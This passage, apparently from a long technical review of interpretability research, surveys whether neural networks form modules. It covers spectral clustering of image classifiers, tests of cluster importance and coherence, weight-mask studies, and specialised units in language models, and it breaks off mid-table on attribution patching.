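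Pruning lowered the n-cut considerably in networks trained without L1 regularisation, but mostly because deleting nine-tenths of the weights makes almost any arrangement of the rest easier to divide. In networks trained without any regularisation, the average n-cut fell by 1.14, compared with 0.98 in their shuffled copies.

Dropout had a clearer effect. In pruned networks trained with dropout, about 70% of a typical group's connection weight led outside the group, compared with 77% in their shuffled copies and 74% in pruned networks trained without dropout. This surprised the researchers because, as *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* points out, one might expect dropout to make neurons spread their weight more widely, which would blur any groups.

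L1 regularisation had the strangest results. Pruned L1 networks were nearly as hard to divide as untrained ones, while their shuffled copies were easier to divide, scoring only 2.72. This is probably because L1 leaves only a few large weights. In the trained network these have to connect, because information must pass through every layer to get from the pixels to the outputs. Shuffling scatters them, so many end up in small, easily separated fragments with few links to the rest of the network.

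Detached fragments also distorted the scores of trained networks. Some of the perceptrons trained with L2 had an n-cut close to zero because small groups of neurons had become detached from the rest. If eleven pairs of neurons were each connected only to each other, and the remaining 1,796 neurons were put in a twelfth group, no edge would cross between groups. The n-cut would be 0, even though nearly the whole network would be in one undivided group.

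When this happened, Filan and colleagues retrained the network until its n-cut was well above zero, because they felt the low score did not reflect most of the network. That seems right, but it means the L2 averages leave out some of the networks that training produced. Shuffled copies can also contain detached fragments. If those copies stayed in the comparison, they made the remaining L2 networks look less clusterable than they should.

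### The number of groups

The choice of 12 groups is somewhat arbitrary, so Filan and colleagues repeated the experiment on pruned perceptrons with two, four, seven and ten. This time they trained ten networks per condition and made 320 shuffled copies of each. For MNIST networks trained with dropout, the share of weight leaving a typical group was:

| Groups | Trained | Shuffled copies | Networks below all copies |
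|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17% | 16% | 0 of 10 |
| 4 | 46% | 51% | 10 of 10 |
| 7 | 60% | 67% | 10 of 10 |
| 10 | 67% | 74% | 10 of 10 |

When Filan and colleagues divided the networks into two groups, none of the 40 they tested on the two datasets was significantly clusterable, with or without dropout. They concluded that their results probably hold for any number of groups that isn't too small.

The layered structure is a likely explanation. With only two groups, the division with the lowest n-cut is probably the one that puts the early layers in one group and the late layers in the other. If the surviving weights are equally dense and have the same average size in every layer, cutting between the first and second hidden layers gives an n-cut of about 0.34, and the measured values were 0.31 to 0.33. Shuffling the weights within a layer does not change the total weight between two layers, so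 this division has the same n-cut in the trained network and in every shuffled copy, which makes them indistinguishable by this measure. With more groups, it soon becomes impossible to divide the network only between layers in this way, because a group that lies entirely inside one layer has no internal edges.

If that explanation is right, the result for two groups comes from a limitation of the test and is not evidence against modules. It would also mean that a low n-cut can reflect only the order of the layers, which the designer chose. The division in the first row is probably the least interesting, even though its 17% looks far better than anything else in the table.

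The choice of task had a larger effect in the 2020 study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, which used four groups and also trained perceptrons on greyscale versions of CIFAR-10's small photographs of animals and vehicles. Without dropout, only one of ten CIFAR-10 networks was more clusterable than all 320 of its shuffled copies, and five were less clusterable than all of theirs. With dropout, nine of ten were more clusterable than all their copies. These networks classified only about 42% of test photographs correctly, so they may be a poor guide to networks that work well. Even so, the results without dropout show that ordinary training and pruning do not reliably produce a clusterable network.

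### Results for convolutional networks

Filan and colleagues trained two kinds of convolutional network. The smaller had three convolutional layers of 64 channels each, and the ones in the table were trained on MNIST. The larger was a version of VGG-16, a deep image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 in colour. Each cell in the table gives the average n-cut of the trained networks, then the average for their shuffled copies, and in brackets how many of the five runs had a lower n-cut than all their shuffled copies.

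| Training | Small, unpruned | Small, pruned | VGG, unpruned | VGG, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.69, 10.67 (0) | 10.46, 10.03 (0) | 8.19, 3.82 (0) | 8.13, 3.60 (0) |
| Dropout | 10.69, 10.70 (0) | 10.27, 10.07 (0) | 8.84, 8.28 (0) | 6.34, 7.98 (5) |
| L1 | 10.31, 5.30 (0) | 9.31, 3.05 (0) | 5.29, 2.07 (0) | 4.70, 0.74 (0) |
| L2 | 8.05, 10.25 (5) | 10.75, 9.76 (0) | 8.55, 2.10 (0) | 8.70, 1.73 (0) |
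| Dropout and L2 | not tested | not tested | 8.36, 8.25 (1) | 6.14, 7.99 (4) |

Most of these networks failed the test. Among the small ones, only those trained with L2 regularisation showed clear relative clusterability, and they lost it after pruning. This is almost the reverse of the perceptron results, in which pruning helped and L2 was unreliable. The small networks behaved similarly on Fashion-MNIST, except that one unregularised run and two dropout runs also passed before pruning.

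One of the 25 unpruned VGGs passed. Pruned VGGs passed in nine of ten runs when trained with dropout and in none when trained without it. Filan and colleagues note that dropout is standard for such networks and pruning is not, so a VGG trained the usual way would probably fail.

Dropout changed the n-cut of the pruned VGGs' shuffled copies more than that of the trained networks. It reduced the trained networks' average from 8.13 to 6.34, making them more clusterable in absolute terms, but raised the shuffled copies' average from 3.60 to 7.98. The networks passed partly because they had become easier to divide, and partly because dropout had evened out the weights enough that a random arrangement was no longer easy to divide. If the shuffled copies had stayed at 3.60, all five networks would have failed by a wide margin.

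The VGG experiment shows why a network's n-cut needs to be compared with that of its shuffled copies. Pruned networks trained with L1 were the most modular VGGs by n-cut alone, with an average of 4.70, which means that only 39% of a typical group's connection weight led outside it. Their shuffled copies averaged 0.74, so the networks were much less modular than random arrangements of their weights.

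### Large image classifiers

The results were more consistent for six networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet. Filan and colleagues compared each with 100 shuffled copies. The last column of this table shows the difference in the share of weight that leaves a typical group.

| Network | n-cut | Shuffled copies | Difference in standard deviations | Difference in share leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
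| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 22 | 3.4 points |
| VGG-19 | 7.33 | 7.66 | 8 | 2.7 points |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 2 | 5.1 points |
| ResNet-34 | 6.32 | 6.38 | about 60 | 0.5 points |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | about 60 | 0.5 points |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 5 | 0.3 points |

Five of the six networks scored below all their copies, and Inception-V3 scored below all but one of its copies. The comparison included only one network of each type, so it doesn't show how much the n-cut would vary if someone trained the same design again.

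The last two columns rank the networks very differently. Measured in standard deviations, the ResNet-34 result is among the strongest in the study, although the exact number is uncertain because Filan and colleagues rounded the standard deviation to 0.001. The practical difference is tiny, with about 52.7% of the weight leaving a typical group in the trained network and 53.1% in a shuffled copy. ResNet-18 has the smallest difference in standard deviations and the largest in share of weight.

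This happens because the standard deviation measures how much the shuffled copies differ from one another. A large network has so many connections that the random effects of shuffling can average out, so all the copies have nearly the same n-cut. If the trained network's n-cut is even slightly different, it then falls far outside their range. A very small p-value can therefore be strong evidence that the weights are not arranged randomly, even when the groups are almost as entangled as random ones.

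Inception-V3 has the lowest n-cut of the six, with 24% of the weight leaving a typical group. Its designers gave it parallel branches, and Filan and colleagues think this modular architecture explains the score. The shuffled copies support this explanation because their n-cuts are nearly as low, so most of the structure that spectral clustering finds in this network was there before training.

Relative clusterability is evidence about whether training has organised the weights, but the absolute figure matters more to an analyst who wants to study one group at a time. The pruned perceptrons trained with dropout were among the clearest successes of the relative test, yet about 70% of the weight attached to a typical group led outside it. An analyst would need to know what most of those outside connections carry before the group made sense.

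### How much weight stays inside a cluster

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, started from the analyst's problem. They wanted to split a layer into parts that researchers could study separately, which is only practical if the parts hardly interact. Their measure takes one table of weights at a time, groups the neurons on both sides of it into *k* clusters, and computes

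*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

A value of 1 means that no weight connects different clusters. If the clusters are the same size and the weights have no pattern, *C* is about 1/*k*. Squaring gives large weights more influence. In the four-neuron example, *C* is 1.45/1.50, or about 0.97, although only 85% of the unsquared weight is inside the two groups. The same network can therefore appear more clustered by this measure than by the n-cut.

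Golechha and colleagues found the clusters with a version of spectral clustering adapted to the two sides of a layer. On a small image classifier trained normally on CIFAR-10, two clusters gave a *C* of about 0.6, where chance would give 0.5. *C* fell as the number of clusters rose. They also tried grouping weights that tended to change together during training, which worked slightly better, but the clusters were still "highly enmeshed".

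They got a similar result for Pythia-70m, a language model with 70 million parameters:

| Clusters | Chance level | Pythia-70m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| 5 | 0.200 | 0.211 |
| 6 | 0.167 | 0.161 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 |

With four or more clusters, the model's values are about at chance, and three of the four are slightly below it. The algorithm is supposed to find good divisions, so values below chance suggest either that there were none to find or that the algorithm did not work well on these weights.

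Even the 0.6 for two clusters may overstate the structure. The chance level of 1/*k* applies to clusters of equal size, which spectral clustering doesn't guarantee. If one cluster held 72% of the neurons on each side of the layer and the other held 28%, *C* would be 0.72² + 0.28², or about 0.6, even with identical weights everywhere. Comparing the network with shuffled copies would help settle this, because the algorithm could produce unequal clusters in the copies too.

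The two studies mostly agree on the facts, although "highly enmeshed" sounds like a contradiction of the 2021 results. Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were often easier to divide than shuffled ones, usually by a few percentage points. Golechha and colleagues found that similar networks were far too entangled for anyone to study their parts in isolation. Together, these findings suggest that ordinary training gives networks some grouping in their weights, but far too little for Filan's original plan.

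Basing either measure on weights also has a drawback. In many networks, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes both scores but not what the network computes.

### Graphs of transformers

The method is difficult to apply to transformers. A perceptron is already close to a graph, since each weight connects two particular neurons, but in an attention layer the strength of the link between two positions in a text depends on the text itself. A forum post, *Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, reviewed Filan and colleagues' approach for use on transformers and summed it up as "this doesn't really work". It says that someone could probably turn attention into a graph somehow, but that no way of doing so seems particularly good.

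One response is to change the architecture. *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025) describes a language model whose weight matrices are suited to analysis as a graph of neurons. It reports that the matrices develop positive modularity (*Q*) during training, which means only that more of the weight lies inside groups than chance would predict. The graph also seems to have a dense core with a looser periphery. The paper describes this as consistent with modular structure, but a single core is not the same as several parts that can be studied separately.

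Researchers can also use units larger than neurons, such as attention heads. Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and pick out different information from the text. Heads and neurons add their outputs to a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which later layers read. Researchers can measure how much the directions in which one head writes to the stream overlap with those in which a later head reads, and use this overlap as the strength of the edge between the two heads.

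Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Connectomics*, calculated such connections for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model in which each set of four heads shares some weights by design. They checked whether heads in the same set had similar incoming connections. Much of the similarity followed from the shared weights. For connections that pass through a head's own unshared query weights, the average similarity was 0.981 within a set and 0.958 between sets. As with ResNet-34, the difference was very small but statistically significant. None of 10,000 random regroupings produced one as large. The researchers also grouped the heads into communities, but by the heads' activity on text rather than by their weights.

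Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, does find communities from weights alone. If *W* is the table of weights with which one component writes to the residual stream, and *R* is the table with which another reads from it, their coupling is

*C* = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This *C* is unrelated to Golechha and colleagues' measure. It runs from 0 to 1, and for components with randomly oriented weights the average of *C*² is exactly 1/*d*, where *d* is the width of the stream. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, *d* is 768, so the chance level is about 0.0013. Having an exact chance level avoids the need to shuffle anything.

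Even so, the choice of baseline mattered as much as it had for image classifiers. On average across the three ways one head can affect another, 47% of GPT-2's connections between heads were at least two standard deviations above chance. A graph with nearly half of all possible edges would be hard to divide into clusters. Wang therefore compared each pair with other pairs of the same kind and the same distance apart in the network, and kept only the exceptional ones. That left 1,051 of 28,512 possible edges among the model's 144 heads.

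Wang then divided this graph with the Louvain algorithm, which repeatedly merges groups to raise *Q* the most and so does not need the number of groups to be set beforehand. It found five communities, and the division was stable across ten runs with different random choices. Each community spans at least eight of the model's 12 layers, so they are not just slices of the network by depth, as the two-group divisions of the perceptrons probably were.

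One community of 30 heads contained all five of the model's known induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. To see whether the other 25 heads helped, Wang gave the model random sequences, each followed by an exact repeat, and froze the outputs of chosen heads at their average values. Freezing the five induction heads removed 61% of the model's improvement on the repeated half. Freezing the whole community removed 95%, while freezing random sets of 30 heads from the same layers typically removed 2%.

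This result is much more useful than a low n-cut, because the grouping pointed to heads whose role nobody would have noticed by testing them one at a time. But it concerns only one of the five communities, which Wang chose because its function was already known.

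## Testing whether clusters do separate jobs

For most clusters, unlike Wang's community of 30 heads, nobody knows which job to test for, or whether there is one. Researchers can't tell from the wiring, because well-separated groups can be duplicates or, like the halves of Béna and Goodman's networks, show little specialisation. They have to run the network and either damage the cluster or record what its neurons respond to.

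### Importance and coherence

Hod and colleagues wanted a test that doesn't require anyone to guess a cluster's job. They imagined an ideally modular network, in which each sub-task is necessary and is performed by only one group of neurons, which does nothing else. Removing a group would lower the network's accuracy, since no other group could perform its sub-task. The neurons in a group would also tend to respond to related features of the input, because they would all contribute to the same sub-task. Hod and colleagues call these properties importance and coherence, and measured both in a range of image classifiers.

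They found the clusters with spectral clustering, using 16 clusters for the small and medium-sized networks and 32 for those trained on ImageNet. They weighted the graph's edges either by the network's weights or by the correlation between neurons' activations, and clustered either the whole network at once or one layer at a time. Where a cluster spanned several layers, they tested its neurons in each layer as a separate group.

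Hod and colleagues compared each group with 19 random groups of the same number of neurons from the same layer. Matching size and layer matters because removing many neurons usually does more damage than removing a few, and some layers are more fragile than others. To measure a group's importance, they disconnected it and recorded how far the network's accuracy fell on test images. They then ranked the real group among the 20.

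A group that does more damage than all 19 random ones gets a score *p* of 0.025, the next rank gets 0.075, and so on down to 0.975 for a group that does the least. For a network with *n* groups, the Fisher statistic is

*F* = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If clustering were no better than picking neurons at random, all 20 ranks would be equally likely and *F* would average 0.98. The logarithm gives most of the influence to the top ranks. A group ranked first adds 3.69 to the sum, while one ranked last adds 0.03.

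The effect measure uses the size of the damage instead of the rank. If removing a group lowers accuracy by *x*, and removing its random counterparts lowers it by μ on average, the group scores 2*x*/(*x* + μ). Hod and colleagues average this score over all groups. The score is 1 when removing the group does as much damage as removing its counterparts, and it cannot exceed 2.

The table gives results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network. For the three smaller networks, the figures are averages over five training runs.

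| Network | Importance, *F* | Importance, effect measure | Coherence for input features, *F* | Coherence for class labels, *F* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.123 | 1.32 | 0.91 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.837 | 1.10 | 0.84 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.682 | 1.46 | 2.12 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.205 | 1.72 | 0.49 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.926 | not tested | 1.13 |

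Every network in the table scored significantly above chance on importance. Across all four clustering methods, 19 of 20 tests were significantly above chance. VGG-16 had the highest figure, 2.54, which would result if 58% of its groups beat all 19 random ones and the rest were spread evenly over the ranks. If each of its groups had scored exactly 1.205 on the effect measure, each would have done about one and a half times as much damage as a random group.

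ResNet18 has a Fisher statistic above chance but an effect measure below 1. These results are compatible because the Fisher statistic responds mainly to groups at the top of the ranking, while the effect measure describes the typical group. Suppose half of a network's groups do three times the average damage of their random counterparts and rank first, while the other half do no damage and rank last. The Fisher statistic is then 1.86, well above chance. The harmful groups score 1.5 on the effect measure and the harmless ones score 0, so the average is 0.75.

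Hod and colleagues count such a result as positive because the method has found some specialised groups, even if most are ordinary. That is reasonable for a screening tool, but the result is less encouraging for an analyst who hopes to explain a whole network module by module.

The effect measure is also biased slightly low. Its formula flattens out as damage increases, so even random groups average less than 1 whenever some do more damage than others. If half of them did 0.5 times the average damage and half did 1.5 times, they would average 0.93. ResNet18's 0.926 has a standard error of 0.045, so it is weak evidence that the typical cluster matters less than a random group. The 0.682 for the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10 is stronger evidence.

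### What the clusters respond to

To test coherence, Hod and colleagues adjusted an image's pixels to excite a whole group of neurons as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly excite all of them, the neurons probably detect related features. By this measure, clusters were more coherent than random groups in 15 of 20 tests. All five failures involved convolutional networks, and the small ones trained on MNIST failed under every clustering method.

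Hod and colleagues found much weaker results when they tested whether clusters were devoted to particular classes, such as ships or the digit 3. One kind of test compared the classes most and least harmed by removing a cluster. Another gave the network the image that most strongly activated the cluster and checked whether the network confidently assigned it to one class. At most six of the 40 tests were significant.

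Both significant results on class-specific damage came from the VGGs trained on CIFAR-10, but the effect measure for their whole-network clusters was only 0.407. So a few clusters affected some classes much more than others, while the typical cluster was less selective than a random group. VGG-16 had an *F* of 0.49, half the chance level. Removing its clusters did more damage overall than removing random groups, but spread the damage more evenly over the classes. Its clusters may detect features that many classes share, so an analyst would probably not find a module for a single class, such as dogs, this way.

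Hod and colleagues got a successful result on a simpler task. They put two narrow handwritten digits side by side and trained perceptrons to give the last digit of their sum. Almost every cluster in the first hidden layer responded mainly to one half of the image, while random groups of neurons were less selective. This is an easy case because neurons in the first layer connect directly to the pixels, and two neurons that take input from the same half share many connections.

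Clusters found from weights did about as well as those found from activations. This surprised Hod and colleagues, because running the network provides more information. The result supports Filan's hope of finding modules without running the network, although testing whether those modules matter would still require running it.

*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) describes image classifiers as "often highly clusterable and locally specialized". The tests support a weaker claim about what clusters do, because they don't identify a cluster's sub-task or show how clusters work together. Hod and colleagues say that importance and coherence may not always help explain a network, and they recommend using the method to decide which clusters to study more closely.

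### Clusters of near-copies

A group can also be important and coherent because its neurons are near-copies of one another, in which case the cluster would do the job of a single neuron. The copies would respond to the same inputs, and removing all of them would do more damage than removing a random group, which would usually leave some copies in place.

Hod and colleagues give two reasons to think that copies don't explain all their results. Clustering by activations should be better at finding copies, but it did not reliably produce more important or coherent groups. They also trained VGGs without dropout or weight decay, both of which encourage redundancy. Groups in these networks still scored above chance on importance under three of the four methods, with *F* between 1.27 and 1.76. The coherence figures reported for these networks are identical to the importance figures, probably by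 mistake, so they add no evidence.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found direct evidence of copying. They trained more than 300 perceptrons on MNIST with different amounts of dropout and weight penalties, measured how similar each pair of neurons in a layer was, and grouped the neurons to make Newman's modularity score, *Q*, as high as possible. Here *Q* compares similarities instead of numbers of connections, and each group contributes

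(share of all similarity inside the group) − (share of all similarity attached to the group)²

where a neuron's attached similarity is the total of its similarities to all the others. The second term is the share that would fall inside the group by chance.

Suppose a layer has four neurons in two pairs. The similarity is 0.5 within each pair and 0.1 between any two neurons from different pairs. The pairs contain 1.0 of the total similarity of 1.4, or 71%. Each pair has half of all similarity attached to it, so the chance level is ¼ + ¼, or 50%, and *Q* is 0.21. If the neurons in each pair become exact copies, with a similarity of 1, and nothing else changes, *Q* rises to 0.33 even though the groups are the same.

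Dropout had much the same effect on the real networks. In the original networks, with 64 neurons in each hidden layer, it raised *Q* more than either weight penalty did, while the number of groups hardly changed. Lange and colleagues had predicted that dropout would lower *Q* by spreading each function over many neurons. They concluded that it makes neurons within a group behave like replicas, perhaps so that when one is switched off, another can pass on similar information. The effect was weaker in wider networks. In deeper networks, for groupings based on how neurons respond to inputs, it was strongest in the early layers.

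This may explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, some of the best results for clusterability reflect duplication rather than division of labour. Lange and colleagues say that the increase in *Q* has little to do with what people ordinarily mean by a module.

### Similar inputs and similar effects

Two neurons can be alike upstream, in what input makes them active, or downstream, in how their activity affects the output. In a digit classifier, for example, two neurons might both respond to a horizontal stroke at the top of the image, but one might raise the score for 5 and the other the score for 7, making them similar upstream and different downstream.

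Lange and colleagues measured upstream similarity by whether two neurons' activations varied together over many images, and by whether the same small changes to the pixels affected both. They measured downstream similarity by whether changing the two neurons' activations had similar effects on the output layer, and by how much one neuron's effect on the loss depended on the other's activity. They used each of these four measures with and without an adjustment for neurons that vary or matter more than others, and grouped each layer's neurons separately under each of the eight resulting measures.

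The upstream measures mostly produced similar groupings of neurons, and so did the downstream measures, but the upstream and downstream groupings had little in common. Very different groupings can sometimes have almost the same *Q*, so Lange and colleagues also took the groups found with one measure and scored them using another. The groups transferred poorly between upstream and downstream measures, which makes it unlikely that the groupings differed only because of chance in the search.

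Training brought the two families of measures slightly closer together. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was already present in untrained networks, so that part is not evidence that training organised the neurons. Agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training.

This counts against the idea that a layer has one natural set of functional modules that the right algorithm would find. It also matters for anyone who wants to name a module and then act on it, because the images that excite a group show what it responds to but may be a poor guide to what switching it off will do. However, the networks were small and did only one task, and Lange and colleagues note that recognising digits may not have a meaningful modular solution. They think the two kinds of grouping might agree better in larger networks with more structured tasks.

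### Starting from the job

Another approach is to choose a job and then look for the part of the network that does it. Csordás and colleagues search among individual weights rather than neurons, because they think a neuron may act like a wire that carries different signals at different times, with separate weights doing the computation for each. Two functions could then share all their neurons but no weights, and a search among neurons could fail to separate them.

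Their method learns a mask, which is a list of the weights to keep:

1. Train the network on the whole task, then freeze its weights.
2. Give every weight a probability of staying in the network, initially 0.9.
3. Train only these probabilities on one sub-task, sampling which weights to keep and penalising high probabilities.
4. Keep the weights whose final probability is above one half and delete the rest.

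The mask can only keep or delete each weight. Rescaling weights might change what the network computes. Even so, learning a mask is a kind of training, and it could assemble a working part that the full network doesn't use in that way. Csordás and colleagues therefore also invert the mask, deleting the weights it kept and keeping the rest. If the network can still do the sub-task, it didn't depend on the deleted weights.

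When they trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, the inverted masks came close to a double dissociation:

| Network | Weights deleted | Accuracy on pair 1 | Accuracy on pair 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | those needed for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Feedforward | those needed for pair 2 | 92% | 21% |
| LSTM | those needed for pair 1 | 2% | 100% |
| LSTM | those needed for pair 2 | 99% | 2% |

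One test used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it remembers, to add two separate pairs of numbers. Deleting the weights for one pair reduced the LSTM's accuracy on that pair almost to the level of guessing, about 1%, and left its ability to add the other pair intact. This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary training can produce functional modules. But each pair had its own inputs and outputs, which made separation easy, and both modules did the same job.

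A harder test gave the network one pair of numbers and a signal indicating whether to add or multiply them. Both operations used the same inputs and outputs, so any separation had to come from the operations themselves. The two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the hidden layers, which suggests some tendency to specialise by function, though the separation was far from complete.

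The overlap is also hard to interpret because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Csordás and colleagues divided the number of shared weights by the number used by at least one of the operations. Even if multiplication used every weight that addition did, this figure would be only 1/3.8, or 26%. They therefore relied mainly on what happened when they deleted weights. When the feedforward network had only the weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation regardless of which one the signal indicated. The LSTM tended to give invalid answers instead, so its two operations were probably less separate.

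### Modules that networks don't reuse

Csordás and colleagues found little reuse of modules even when they tried to make it easy. In one experiment, a network learned a series of tasks using MNIST digits, with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. The researchers reset the first layer each time so that it could learn to unscramble the image and pass it to the layers that already recognised digits. The network still used mostly new weights in its later layers until it had no spare capacity.

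Reuse did increase when Csordás and colleagues started each new mask with a probability of about 0.88 for weights already in use and 0.27 for the others. The network could therefore share weights, but it didn't learn to do so without this help. They suggest that this is because the weights in a standard network have to move information to the right place and transform it at the same time. To use one adder for two pairs of numbers, the network must deliver both pairs to it in the same format, which seems hard to learn.

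They also tested whether networks learn general rules, using a collection of simple commands called SCAN. The network has to turn "jump twice", for example, into two jump actions. They first trained an LSTM and a transformer on commands of every kind, then trained masks on examples that included "jump" only by itself and other verbs in longer commands. A network with a general rule for "twice" would need the same weights for jumping twice as for walking twice, so the mask should have kept them.

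Accuracy on the omitted commands fell sharply. In the LSTM, the mask deleted almost half the output weights for the jump action. The full network evidently used separate weights for particular word combinations, although the same rules applied to all of them. Csordás and colleagues saw a similar pattern in school-style math problems, where a mask trained on easy examples removed weights that the network needed for harder examples of the same kind.

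These results count against reusable modules, the kind that would help an analyst most. If a network learns a new copy or special case each time a function recurs, an analyst who understands one adder still has to find and check the others. Retraining one copy would not correct a fault in the rest.

Csordás and colleagues did find weights devoted to particular classes in CIFAR-10 classifiers. They trained a mask on nine of the ten classes, leaving the output layer unchanged. Accuracy dropped substantially on the missing class but only slightly on the others. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to mistake aeroplanes for birds or ships, which also often appear against a blue background.

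This is consistent with Hod and colleagues' failure to find clusters for class labels. Weights that only one class needs can be scattered among neurons that serve many classes and are spread across many clusters. A functional module can therefore exist without forming a group that spectral clustering would find.

### Faces and objects

Stronger separation can appear when a network learns two quite different visual tasks. *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks* (Dobs, Martinez-Trujillo and colleagues, 2022) examined why the human brain has regions specialised for faces. Networks trained to recognise both faces and objects developed separate parts for the two. Nancy Kanwisher, one of the researchers, said the team had not built anything specific to faces into the network. According to MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition*, the early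 steps used general visual processing and the final stages had components dedicated to faces.

This is clearer evidence for functional modules than the tests of clusters, because the parts have different jobs that a person can name. But Dobs and colleagues knew which jobs to look for. Like the networks that learned to add and multiply, theirs shared much of the early processing, so the face module could not work alone.

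A neuron's selective response to faces doesn't show that the network uses it to recognise them. In *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, Song, Baek and colleagues (2020) randomly rearranged the weights of AlexNet, an image classifier, and measured its responses to faces and 15 other classes of image. Some neurons in its last convolutional layer were selective for faces even though the network had never learned to recognise anything. Selectivity can therefore come from the architecture and chance, so ablation is a better test of whether the network uses a neuron to recognise faces.

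A module's job may change while the network runs. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation at each time step in their recurrent networks with two halves. When only one digit was visible, the half meant for the other digit began to specialise in the visible one too. Once both digits appeared, each half specialised in its own digit, but this specialisation then declined as the halves exchanged information. The decline was faster when there were more connections between the halves. A test at one time step could therefore find specialisation that is gone a few steps later.

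## Specialised sets of neurons in language models

The networks in those tests learned one task or a few, which the researchers had chosen. A large language model learns many, from matching verbs to their subjects to guessing how a person feels, so there are more tasks in which separate sets of neurons could specialise. Researchers can also pose almost any of these tasks as text and record how every neuron responds.

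### Neurons that are active together

The first attempts to group a transformer's neurons aimed to save computation. *MoEfication* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2021) studied T5, a family of language models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, and found that most MLP neurons are inactive on any one input. In the largest model, 80% of inputs activated fewer than 3% of the neurons. A computer could skip the inactive neurons, but this is practical only if the active ones come in groups.

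Zhang and colleagues made a graph of the neurons in each MLP, weighting the link between two neurons by how often and how strongly they were active together. They split the graph into groups of 32 neurons, which they called experts, and trained a small router to predict which experts an input would need. The models kept over 95% of their performance on language-understanding tests while running only 10% to 30% of their MLP parameters.

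Sparse activity alone probably doesn't explain this. If 3% of neurons were active at random, a group of 32 would contain at least one active neuron with probability 1 − 0.97³², or about 62%, so the router would have to run most of the groups to include every active neuron. The models can presumably work without a few weakly active neurons, which weakens this argument. Still, neurons that are active together do seem to form groups, although this doesn't show that each group has its own function.

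*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (2023), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, reports that neurons mostly specialise in one function, that neurons with the same function are concentrated in particular experts, and that disturbing those experts' activations significantly affects the function. The grouping also stabilised early in training, before the individual neurons did.

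### A test from neuroscience

Neuroscientists locate the brain's language areas by comparing a person's brain activity in response to sentences and to lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same contrast to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the units that responded most strongly to the sentences relative to the non-words. These units are the individual numbers in each layer's output, not neurons inside the MLPs.

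In ten models, setting a chosen 0.125% of the units to zero clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while zeroing the same number of random units had little effect. With 1% of its units zeroed in this way, Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". With random units zeroed instead, it finished the sentence normally.

The results for reasoning were mixed. To find units specialised for mathematics, AlKhamissi and colleagues compared units' responses to hard and easy arithmetic. To find units for reasoning about minds, they compared responses to ten stories about people with false beliefs and ten about outdated photographs, which also misrepresent the world but involve no beliefs. They found evidence of specialised units for mathematics in three of ten models and for reasoning about minds in four.

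*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) repeated the reasoning tests on 11 language models and five models that also handle images. Removing the selected units did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones, and on one mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. On all three belief tests, removing units selected with the arithmetic contrast harmed performance more than removing those selected with the belief contrast. Jamaa and colleagues suggest that the contrasts were too narrow, since the arithmetic one covered only addition and subtraction.

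The language result has a possible flaw too. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that setting a unit to zero gives the rest of the network a value it rarely encounters, which can break the model whatever the unit did. Some units also have values up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. Comparing activity levels tends to select these units, and even small errors in their values can be disastrous. Random sets would contain few of them, so comparing against random units doesn't solve the problem.

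AlKhamissi and colleagues observed that a model without its language units cannot do any task given to it in words. By contrast, people with damage confined to the brain's language areas can often still do arithmetic and reason. The models may fail because they can no longer process the question or because they have lost units that every task depends on. This experiment cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

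### Minimal pairs and attribution patching

Han and colleagues chose neurons by how much they contributed to the right answer, not by how active they were. Each task consists of minimal pairs, or pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. In an addition task, the original prompt might be 86 + 15 and the alternative 86 + 16. In a grammar task, "The keys on the table" calls for "are" and "The key on the table" calls for "is".

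The direct way to measure a neuron's contribution is to run the model on the original prompt, replace that neuron's activation with its value from the alternative prompt, and see how far the model's preference for the original answer falls. But the models in this study have between 1.3 and 2.5 million MLP neurons, and each would need its own run. Attribution patching estimates the effect for all of them at once, using one run on each prompt and one calculation of gradients:

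attribution = (activation on original prompt − activation on alternative prompt) × gradient

Here the gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the original answer rises as the neuron's activation rises. The table applies the formula to four invented neurons in the grammar task.

| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Gradient | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
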